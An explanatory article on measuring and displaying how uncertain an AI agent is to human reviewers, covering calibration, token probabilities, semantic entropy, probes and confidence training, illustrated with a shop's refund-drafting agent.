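# Showing reviewers how uncertain an AI agent is: confidence scores, missing evidence and source dates

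## What would an honest signal of uncertainty tell a reviewer?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as search, files or code. Companies that use agents to handle customer messages, software or paperwork often have a reviewer who accepts, edits, rejects or investigates the results. Reviewers rarely have time to check everything, so developers look for confidence signals, which are measurements that can help reviewers find the outputs most likely to be wrong. These signals can come from the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, from comparing repeated answers, from asking the model how sure it is, or from the documents it found.

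Meteorologists were using the underlying statistics to score probability forecasts in 1950, but researchers have only recently applied them to agents. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) classified 120 papers on the uncertainty of language models and found almost no work on agents from before 2024.

### A refund and its reviewer

Suppose a customer asks an online shop for a refund on "my October order". The agent opens the customer's account, picks out a pair of boots that arrived 45 days ago, searches the company's policy documents and finds a returns page with a 60-day limit. It drafts a reply saying that the order is inside the 60-day window and that the shop will return $120 to the customer's card. A reviewer sees the draft and must accept it or check it.

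Shops already buy software for this. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) covers an Amazon Web Services announcement of 30 November 2026. Chatbots sometimes fill gaps with invented answers that sound like company policy, and according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for these mistakes.

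OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an agent as a model with tools and instructions. It gives refund approval as an example of a suitable task, because such decisions depend on judgement and exceptions. The shop's agent has tools to look up orders, search the policy documents and issue the payment. Searching before writing is called retrieval-augmented generation. The system uses the request as a query, retrieves a few passages, and gives the model both the request and the passages. The model then writes its answer one word fragment at a time, with all of that text as context, but it may use the passages incorrectly or not at all.

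Review usually happens just before a step that is hard to undo. In the set-up described in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the model can choose an action such as cancelling an order, but the run pauses until a person approves or rejects it. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamp approvals, and recommends pausing only for high-risk operations, with enough context for a real decision. OpenAI's guide likewise suggests rating each tool by reversibility and financial impact. Such ratings can distinguish refunds from address look-ups, but a confidence signal should help the reviewer tell a good refund draft from a bad one, which the ratings cannot do.

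### Four things a score can be about

"Confidence: 92%" beside the refund draft could mean several things.

The signal could describe the wording. A model's token probabilities measure how likely it was to produce the words it did, but the same meaning can be worded in many ways. Lin and colleagues give the example of "Paris" and "It's Paris", which are different strings but the same answer. A low score on the sentence about the return window might only reflect a choice between "60 days" and "two months".

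It could describe one claim, such as "the return window is 60 days". Here Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, draw a distinction that matters a good deal to the reviewer. A claim is faithful if the retrieved passages support it, and factual if it is true. Say the shop cut its window to 30 days on 1 October and left the old page online. The claim in the draft is then faithful and false. The reverse also happens, when a model adds a true statement that none of the passages contain. Fadeeva and colleagues build their estimate from both possibilities:

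P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true if faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true if unfaithful)

In an invented example, a claim has a 90% chance of being faithful to its source, an 80% chance of being true if it is faithful, and a 40% chance of being true if it is not. Its overall chance of being true is 76%, so an interface that displayed the 90% as "confidence" would overstate that chance by 14 percentage points.

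The score could also describe the evidence. If the boots were on sale and the search missed a separate page that excludes sale items from refunds, every sentence in the draft could match the documents the agent found and the refund would still be a mistake.

The score could also describe the whole task. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) define an agent's confidence as the probability that it accomplished what it had to do, and break success into smaller claims that must all hold. For the refund, these would include the right order, the policy in force and the correct amount. The task fails if any claim is false, so a score for one claim can't be used as the score for the whole task. Even a single score for the whole task describes a long task poorly.

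These readings suggest that a confidence signal is honest if its label names the event it predicts and held-out data show that it does predict that event. Held-out data are cases that nobody used to build or tune the signal. "Confidence: 92%" fails this test because nobody can tell what has a 92% chance of being true. "Chance that the stated return window is correct: 92%" names an event, so the shop can test the signal by establishing which window really applied to each past draft and comparing it with the window the draft stated.

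The test is simple to run. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that the standard measures need only a score and a judgement of correctness for each example. Yet developers seldom publish the results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the technical reports and model cards they checked for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Even a published figure would describe the developer's benchmark questions, so the shop would still have to run the test on its own refunds.

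### Calibration and discrimination in 100 drafts

A signal can predict the overall error rate accurately without showing which drafts are more likely to be wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 refund drafts are right. System A gives every draft a confidence score of 80%. System B gives 60 drafts a score of 95%, and 57 of them are right. It gives the other 40 a score of 57.5%, and 23 of them are right.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the outputs marked 80%, about 80% should be right. Both systems manage this perfectly. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts outputs into groups by their score and averages the gap between score and reality:

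ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of outputs) × |observed accuracy − average confidence|

A has one group, with a gap of zero. B has two groups, with rates of 95% (57 out of 60) and 57.5% (23 out of 40). Both rates match B's stated confidence, so its ECE is also zero.

Discrimination is how well a signal ranks right outputs above wrong ones. It is commonly measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right output has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 80 right drafts and 20 wrong ones, there are 1,600 possible pairs. Under System B, the right draft has the higher mark in 969 pairs, the wrong draft has it in 69, and the remaining 562 are ties, which count as half. The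 AUROC is therefore 1,250 out of 1,600, or about 0.78. Under System A, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes the same case, in which a signal is perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

A reviewer who has time to check 40 drafts, and catches every error in them, would find 17 of the 20 errors by checking B's 40 low-marked drafts. With A, the reviewer has no reason to pick one draft over another, and would find about 8 errors by checking 40 at random.

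It helps to add a third system, C, which sorts the drafts exactly as B does but inflates the marks, to 99% and 90%.

| System | Marks | ECE | AUROC | Errors found in 40 checks | Drafts checked under a rule of "check anything below 85%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all 100 | 0 | 0.50 | about 8 | 100 |
| B | 95% on 60, 57.5% on 40 | 0 | 0.78 | 17 | 40 |
| C | 99% on 60, 90% on 40 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 17 | 0 |

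Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration in deployment, because it ignores whether confidence scores match actual accuracy. System C supports their view when a team uses a fixed threshold, because the rule passes all 20 errors. But for a reviewer with a fixed number of checks, C is as good as B and far better than the perfectly calibrated A. Which measure matters more therefore depends on how the team uses the scores.

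The Brier score, which reflects both qualities, doesn't settle the question either. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. B scores 0.126, A 0.160 and C 0.169. C ranks last even though a reviewer making 40 checks would find twice as many errors with C as with A.

King and colleagues found a case close to System A when they tested ways of estimating whether coding agents had fixed real software bugs, using a benchmark called SWE-Bench Verified. One method used the probability that a second model gave to the agent's final action. Its ECE was fairly low, at 0.10, but its AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The ECE was low because the scores clustered near the overall success rate, averaging 0.69 when the agents solved 73% of tasks. Asking a model to read the agent's record and state a probability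 gave a worse ECE, 0.18, but a better AUROC, 0.66. A team that compared only ECE would have chosen the first method, even though its scores could not help reviewers decide which fixes to check.

An AUROC of 0.78 would be a good result for refunds. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports values between 0.47 and 0.60 for common signals, using GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 in simulated retail customer service, a setting much like the shop's. These figures are a reason to test the signals, but a poor guide to what a shop would find today, because both models are well behind current ones.

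Small tests also give imprecise accuracy figures. Among 60 drafts marked 95%, one more error lowers the observed accuracy by 1.7 points, and 60 drafts are too few to reliably distinguish a true accuracy of 95% from 90%. ECE depends on how the analyst groups the scores, so a single ECE value reported without the grouping method is weak evidence.

### Missing knowledge and ambiguous requests

A score of 57.5% gives the reviewer a reason to open a draft but doesn't indicate what to do next, which depends on where the uncertainty comes from.

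Some of the agent's uncertainty would shrink with more evidence. If the agent is unsure whether the 60-day page is still in force, another search or a question to the policy team can settle it. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty. But if the customer's account holds a second October order, for a coat, no policy document can establish which order the customer meant. Statisticians call this kind of ambiguity aleatoric uncertainty, which more knowledge of the subject would not remove.

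Lin and colleagues recommend asking for clarification when the request is ambiguous, and searching further or handing the case over when a fact is missing. They stress that a score merging the two kinds of uncertainty cannot by itself identify the right remedy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend abstaining when the request is ambiguous, because they treat that uncertainty as irreducible. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a model that must answer a fixed question cannot remove the ambiguity, whereas an agent in a conversation can ask "the boots or the coat?". Oh and colleagues base their account of agents on this ability to reduce uncertainty by asking questions and looking things up. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) discusses proposals to drop the two-way split for agents and give underspecified requests their own category.

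However, agents may not ask for clarification even when they could. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) compared how models respond when asked directly whether a question is ambiguous with how they respond when asked to answer it. Models that recognised the ambiguity when asked about it did not mention it unprompted. Giving them retrieved documents made their answers more accurate, but also made them less likely to ask a clarifying question or indicate that they needed more information, whether or not the question was ambiguous.

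In the refund case, this finding means that a successful search for the returns page could make the agent less likely to mention the coat. The reviewer would then get a fluent, well-sourced draft that may be about the wrong order. A line reading "two orders match this request" would help more than any percentage, and the reviewer can check it in seconds.

### Overreliance and appropriate reliance

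Good marks are of no use if the reviewer makes bad decisions with them, so the decisions need to be measured too. Overreliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong, such as approving the $120 when the window had closed. Underreliance is rejecting one that is right, which in the shop means refusing a customer money they are owed. Appropriate reliance is accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes reliance, which is observable behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. For example, a reviewer with a long queue may distrust the agent but approve its drafts anyway.

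A measure of reliance has to count both overreliance (accepting wrong drafts) and underreliance (rejecting good ones). A reviewer who approves all 100 drafts without reading them is right 80 times but accepts all 20 wrong drafts. One who rejects everything avoids overreliance but turns down 80 good replies. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines appropriate reliance as avoiding both errors. Extra checking takes time but is not underreliance, because a reviewer who opens B's 40 low-marked drafts can still approve the 23 that are correct.

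Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found the field divided over how to measure people's use of advice. Ten of the studies measured only whether people ended up following right advice and refusing wrong advice. Another ten also looked at what each person would have decided alone, because a person who agrees with right advice may have thought so already. The second approach requires people to make their own decision first, and 20 of the 22 experiments collected one at least some of the time. Reviewers of agents normally see the finished draft before they have formed a view. The shop can therefore use its ordinary records to count the wrong refunds that its reviewers approved, once it learns which were wrong. But it can't tell whether they recognised the 80 good drafts as good or approved them without checking, unless it has them decide a sample of cases before they see the draft.

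## What do token probabilities and repeated sampling measure?

To write each word, a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. A developer can turn these probabilities into a confidence score for the refund draft with little extra computation. A developer who can't get the probabilities can run the same request several times and count how often the answers agree. Both methods measure how likely the model is to produce one answer rather than another. Answers that score high are often right, but some wrong answers score just as high.

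### From tokens to a score

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model takes all the text so far and computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / sum over all tokens j of exp(zⱼ / T)

Here z is the raw score and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the output is. Suppose three tokens have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, and all other tokens are negligible. The leading token has a probability of 67% at a temperature of 1 and 87% at a temperature of 0.5, although the model and its raw scores are unchanged. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

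Programming interfaces usually report the natural logarithm of a probability, called the log-probability. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so values near 0 mean near-certainty. In *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, Dong (2025), who works at Google, describes a model labeling a hesitant restaurant review as positive, negative or neutral. The model picks "Neutral" with a log-probability of −0.0214, which converts to 98%. "Positive" has −4.82, or 0.8%. Dong suggests sending a case to a person when the top two labels are close.

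A label like this takes one token, but a sentence takes many, so the developer has to combine their probabilities. Suppose three tokens in the refund draft have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Multiplying them gives 0.36, the probability that the model writes exactly those tokens in that order. Software can do the same calculation by adding the natural logarithms: −0.105 − 0.693 − 0.223 = −1.022. Averaging the logarithms instead gives −0.341, which converts back to a geometric mean of 0.71. An interface that defines uncertainty as one minus this mean would display 0.29. The developer could also use the lowest token probability, 0.5.

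A reviewer could easily read 0.29 as a 29% chance of error, but nothing in the calculation involves checking whether the draft is right.

The choice of method matters more as texts get longer. A product of token probabilities shrinks with every added token, so long answers score lower. Averaging corrects for length, but Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues write in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) that this correction has little theoretical justification, despite some success in practice. Averaging can also hide a single improbable token. The table compares two invented 100-token drafts that differ only in the token for the refund amount.

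| Method | Every token at 0.99 | Amount at 0.5, the rest at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Geometric mean | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| Lowest value | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The mean barely changes, even though the amount may be the token that matters most to the customer. The lowest value reveals the problem, but it would fall just as far if the model had split its probability between "Hi" and "Hello". A shop that cares about the amount can score only the tokens that state it.

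### Probable wording and true claims

Even a score for the right tokens depends on the wording. Suppose the model gives "60 days" a probability of 0.45, "sixty days" 0.40 and "30 days" 0.15. It has put 85% of its probability on a 60-day window, but that probability is split between two phrasings, so the leading one scores only 0.45. The score makes the model look less certain of its answer than it is.

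A false claim with a high probability is worse for a reviewer. Models learn their probabilities from text, so they can give a high probability to a falsehood that many web pages repeat. Documents the agent retrieves can have the same effect. If the agent reads "60 days" on the shop's outdated returns page just before it writes the draft, "60" may get a probability close to 1.

Dong proposes using the average log-probability to measure how well retrieved text supports an answer, and shows that it rises when a search finds relevant documents. At best, this measures faithfulness to the retrieved text, so a draft based on the outdated page could still score well.

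### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, designed semantic entropy to deal with the synonym problem. The method has three steps:

1. Put the same question to the model several times, with random sampling switched on. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other in the context of the question. A language model makes this judgement.
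3. Compute the entropy of the groups, which is zero when all the answers share one meaning and grows as they spread out.

With p as the share of answers in a group, the formula is:

entropy = −(sum over groups of p × ln p)

Suppose a developer asks a model for the capital of France ten times and gets "Paris" five times, "The capital is Paris" four times and "Lyon" once. If each wording counts as a separate answer, the entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.94 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). Grouping the answers by meaning combines the nine that say Paris and lowers the entropy to −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.33 nats, which reflects only the disagreement between Paris and Lyon.

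The full method weights each answer by its token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that counting answers, as in this example, worked about as well, so the method can be used even when a provider doesn't reveal the probabilities.

The grouping step can separate answers that are compatible. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave the year while others gave the exact date. The software put these compatible answers in different groups and reported uncertainty. In the shop, "60 days" and "60 days from delivery" could cause the same false alarm, or the difference could be one the reviewer should see.

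Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of six models and five sets of questions. Its average AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings. The models, which included Llama 2 and Falcon, are now old. The researchers also withheld the source passages that came with some of the questions, because models that could read them made too few errors to study. The shop's agent normally has passages to read. Oh and colleagues' much lower figures come from simulated retail service, which is closer to the shop's setting.

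A refund draft also contains several claims, and two good drafts may order them differently. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues separated the claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. For the refund, one question would be "What is the return window?" A draft with five claims and one question for each would need 15 extra answers, plus the calls that write the questions and compare the answers. In a test on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, the method detected errors better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

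With an agent, the developer must also decide how much of the run to repeat. Ten new drafts based on the same order and returns page will probably agree, because the agent had already picked the boots and found the page. Repeating the whole run ten times might reveal that it sometimes picks the coat, but that costs about ten times as much as a single run, and the shop can't let the agent issue ten refunds to see whether they match. Lin and colleagues point out that each step depends on the agent's own earlier output, so errors at different steps are correlated. They add that some uncertainty comes from the agent's tools and surroundings and can't be measured by examining the model.

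### Errors that survive repetition

If all ten answers had been "Lyon", the entropy would have been zero, the best possible score. Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that a new random draw can change them. They say the method doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong, for example because its training data contained a common misconception.

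*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well semantic entropy and token probabilities detect errors that a model repeats. An error counted as repeated if the model gave a wrong answer and then gave the same answer, in meaning, in all 15 further samples. Across four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 on repeated errors. The AUROCs for token probabilities also fell, from 0.65–0.86 to 0.46–0.63.

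An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tended to look more certain than right ones. The way Tan and colleagues selected the errors largely explains this, since every repeated error had perfect agreement and some right answers did not. More worryingly, repeated errors made up a growing share of all errors as models in the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families got larger, because the number of varying errors fell sharply while the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly.

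Much newer models show a similar pattern, at least in part. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture are not steaming. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure, which requires right answers in 16 runs (four for each variant in a family).

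If every run had an independent 97% chance of success, 16 runs in a row would all succeed only 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

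Kelly and colleagues' accuracy figures can also be used to calculate how likely it is that, after one wrong answer, three more samples for the same question will all be wrong too. The chance is about 50% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model in the test, about 60% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and over 90% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest, though Astra's figure is based on only a dozen or so questions. Wrong answers can differ from one another, which would still raise the entropy, but the accuracy figures don't show how often this happened. These rates don't carry over to refunds, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had already failed, and nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

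Rewording a question may catch errors that repeating it misses. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four variants. Some variants changed details that affect the answer, so this is not a direct test of rewording.

The developer could also ask a different model. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error and found that the larger Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of them. Kelly and colleagues found more overlap between models. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few problems. Whether a second model helps the shop depends largely on where the error comes from. If it reads the same outdated returns page, it would probably write "60 days" as well.

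### How post-training changes the signals

Developers train a model in two stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text produces a base model, which is good at predicting the next token. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for answers that people or automatic checks approve.

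According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), papers from 2022 onwards have found that base models' token probabilities are generally well calibrated and that post-training worsens their calibration. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended this work to agreement between samples, grouping answers by meaning and using the largest group's share as the confidence score. Base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

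Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation and prove parts of it. Suppose that, for each question in a set, a base model puts 70% of its probability on answers with one meaning, and that meaning is right for 60% of the questions. Shifting some probability away from it would improve the model's predictions, so pre-training tends to close the gap between probability and accuracy. This requires the model to estimate which answer it will reach before it writes the first token, which it often can't do when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning.

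Reinforcement learning instead trains a model to maximise rewards. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared training methods on a small Qwen model and concluded that this causes overconfidence, while supervised fine-tuning gives calibrated scores. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) tracked a 2.8-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning and found that its probabilities for the first token became steadily more concentrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe evidence that the chat format also affects confidence, with post-trained models more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

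*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that post-training changes the ranking of drafts as well as inflating their scores. If it only inflated the scores, it would turn the earlier System B into System C. The ranking would stay the same, and the shop could correct the labels.

One study trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of mathematics problems. The first learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions. The second was trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. The third wrote its own solutions and learned to match the larger model's token probabilities on them, a method called on-policy distillation. The study's confidence score measures how much a few tokens dominate the alternatives at each step, regardless of which token the model picks.

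Li and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence before any reasoning predicted which problems it would solve. They also sampled many solutions to each problem and took a majority vote, first among all the solutions and then among only the 10% with the highest confidence. The table gives averages over four sets of problems.

| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote among all | Accuracy, vote among most confident 10% |
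|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model tended to be more confident early in a solution on problems that it went on to fail. Yet selecting the solutions with the highest confidence, measured over the complete solution, raised accuracy by 5.4 points. After distillation, early confidence was informative, but later in a solution the model became more confident in its wrong attempts than in its right ones.

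An average over the whole text mixes reliable stretches with misleading ones. Li and colleagues got better results for the reinforcement-learning version by using only the last 40% of each solution, although they chose that stretch using one of the four test sets. The study covers only one small model and only mathematics, so it doesn't show which part of a refund draft a shop should score. The shop still has reason to repeat its tests whenever the provider updates the model, because new post-training could weaken or even reverse a signal.

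### Which providers return log-probabilities

Many developers can no longer run such tests on token probabilities, because several leading commercial models do not return them.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have that setting. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so developers using either of those models would have to turn off reasoning to get the probabilities.

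Developers had trouble getting token probabilities from OpenAI's previous generation of models, even with reasoning switched off. The forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* describes server errors when developers asked GPT-5.2 for more than one alternative token. Another post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, describes empty results when the developer required the output in a fixed format. This is a particular problem for agents, which often use a fixed format to pass an order number or an amount to a tool. Probabilities for those few tokens would be among the easiest to interpret.

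Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025, with Dong's guide. Developers in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later found that their requests to Gemini 3 and 3.1 had begun to fail. J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, and Google staff replied in August 2026 that the system was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". J_Kvt could still get log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash, though a developer in the other thread had lost them on 2.5 as well. The staff reply does not cover Gemini 4, so a team using that model would have to check whether it returns them.

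Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets code written for OpenAI's models call Claude. The interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that field empty. It gives no error message, so a developer who moves a working system to Claude could lose the log-probabilities without noticing.

Repeated sampling is still possible with all of these models, but developers have less control over it. Anthropic's interface returns one answer per request, so ten samples take ten calls, and its recent models reject any temperature below 1. OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting when reasoning is on. Semantic entropy depends on how much the sampled answers vary, and the shop must accept whatever variety the provider's settings produce. Forcing more variety adds cost and instability, according to *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based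 Hallucination Detection* (2026).

### Signals from a model's internal activity

A team that runs an open model on its own machines can read all the token probabilities, as well as the hidden states, which are lists of numbers the model computes between input and output. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to use the hidden states to predict whether an answer is right. Training a probe requires past answers already marked right or wrong.

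Probes did better than semantic entropy on the repeated errors that Tan and colleagues collected. The probes' AUROCs were 0.75 to 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same collection, and 0.69 to 0.79 when they came from different ones. Adding a probe on a second model, which read the first model's answer, raised the same-collection AUROCs to between 0.81 and 0.93. Probes on hidden states can therefore detect some errors that agreement between answers cannot, although they also did worse on repeated errors than on varying ones.

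Farquhar and colleagues got weaker results with a simpler probe. Its average AUROC was 0.69, lower than semantic entropy's, and it performed worse when the test questions differed from the training questions. Both studies used models that are small or old by current standards, so neither gives a reliable estimate for recent models.

Other methods use a model's hidden states to estimate another measure of uncertainty. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) predicts semantic entropy from them without repeated sampling. But even a perfect prediction would give a good score to an error that the model repeats across samples. *BaseCal* (2026) uses a post-trained model's hidden states to recover the better-calibrated confidence of its base model.

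To train its own probe, the shop would need past refunds with known outcomes, and it would have to retest the probe after any change in its products or policies. A probe also can't supply information that never reached the model. If the agent found only the old returns page, its hidden states contain nothing about the new 30-day limit.

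## Can a model or an agent judge its own work?

The cheapest way to get a confidence score is to ask the agent for one. The shop can instruct its agent to end every refund draft with a number for how likely the draft is to be right. This works with any provider because the number is ordinary text, and it adds only a few tokens. But the model writes the number the same way it writes the rest of the draft, and most training never compares that number with what turned out to be true.

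### Stated confidence on a single answer

Developers can ask a model to state its confidence as a probability, a score from 0 to 9, or a word such as "low" or "high". They usually ask after the model has answered, so that its reasoning is part of the input. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used three small open models to collect ten answers to each problem in a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the confidence values for wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as those for right answers.

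One of the three, Qwen3-8B, answered 59% of questions correctly across eight sets of mathematics problems, with an ECE of 0.34. On eight sets of other questions, mostly factual, it answered 45% correctly, with an ECE of 0.47. The AUROCs were 0.72 and 0.66, so the scores contained some information about which answers were wrong. But a reviewer would have had trouble using it because nearly all the scores were at the top of the scale.

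Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers usually rewards a correct final answer and ignores the model's stated confidence. Lee and Lee (2026) measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B in *RL-ARC*. Training for correctness alone raised the model's accuracy on mathematics from 41% to 57%, but its stated confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.58 to 0.45.

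### Rewarding calibrated numbers

Developers can change the reward so that the number counts too. The usual choice subtracts the answer's Brier score:

reward = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.04 at 20%.

Under this rule, overstating confidence raises the expected penalty. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it writes 60%, its expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If it writes 90%, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. In general, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², where p is the true chance of being right and c is the stated confidence, so it is lowest when c equals p. The first term of the reward is necessary because a model could otherwise avoid nearly all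 the penalty by giving wrong answers with a confidence of zero.

In practice, the clustering tends to persist after this training. Reinforcement learning has the model write many responses, scores them, and makes the better-scoring ones more likely, so it can only learn from confidence values the model already writes. Wang and colleagues prove that the push on any confidence value is at most proportional to how often the model writes it, so a value that appears once in a thousand responses barely moves. After they trained Qwen3-8B with the Brier reward, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

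Their remedy is to teach the model to use a wider range of confidence scores first. They sampled 50 responses to each training question and gave each response a target score halfway between the question's success rate and that response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 were right, a right response got a target of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2. They then fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of responses for each target before applying the Brier reward. Compared with using the reward alone, this lowered ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on the other questions. Accuracy rose by nearly two points on both. AUROC on the other questions rose only from 0.69 to 0.71.

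Calibration training can reduce accuracy. Lee and Lee compared correctness-only training, the Brier reward, and their own method, which has the model rate its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. Their method penalises a gap between the two ratings when the answer is right, and high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. The models were trained on mathematics, and the last two columns show averages for six unfamiliar sets of questions.

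| Model | Training reward | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, other | ECE, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness only | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| | Brier | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| | Lee and Lee's | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Llama-8B | Correctness only | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 |
| | Brier | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
| | Lee and Lee's | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

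The Brier reward lowered the Llama model's mathematics score by more than seven points. But on Qwen3-8B, Wang and colleagues found slightly higher accuracy with the Brier reward than with correctness-only training. A more persistent problem is that better-calibrated confidence scores may still rank answers poorly. On the unfamiliar questions, Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC was 0.54 with either calibration method, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

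*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain on factual questions. After training with a reward algebraically equivalent to the one above, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 89% to 4%. The trained model's confidence scores also helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.166, while a model that gave every answer 36% confidence would score 0.230, even though its ECE would also be near zero.

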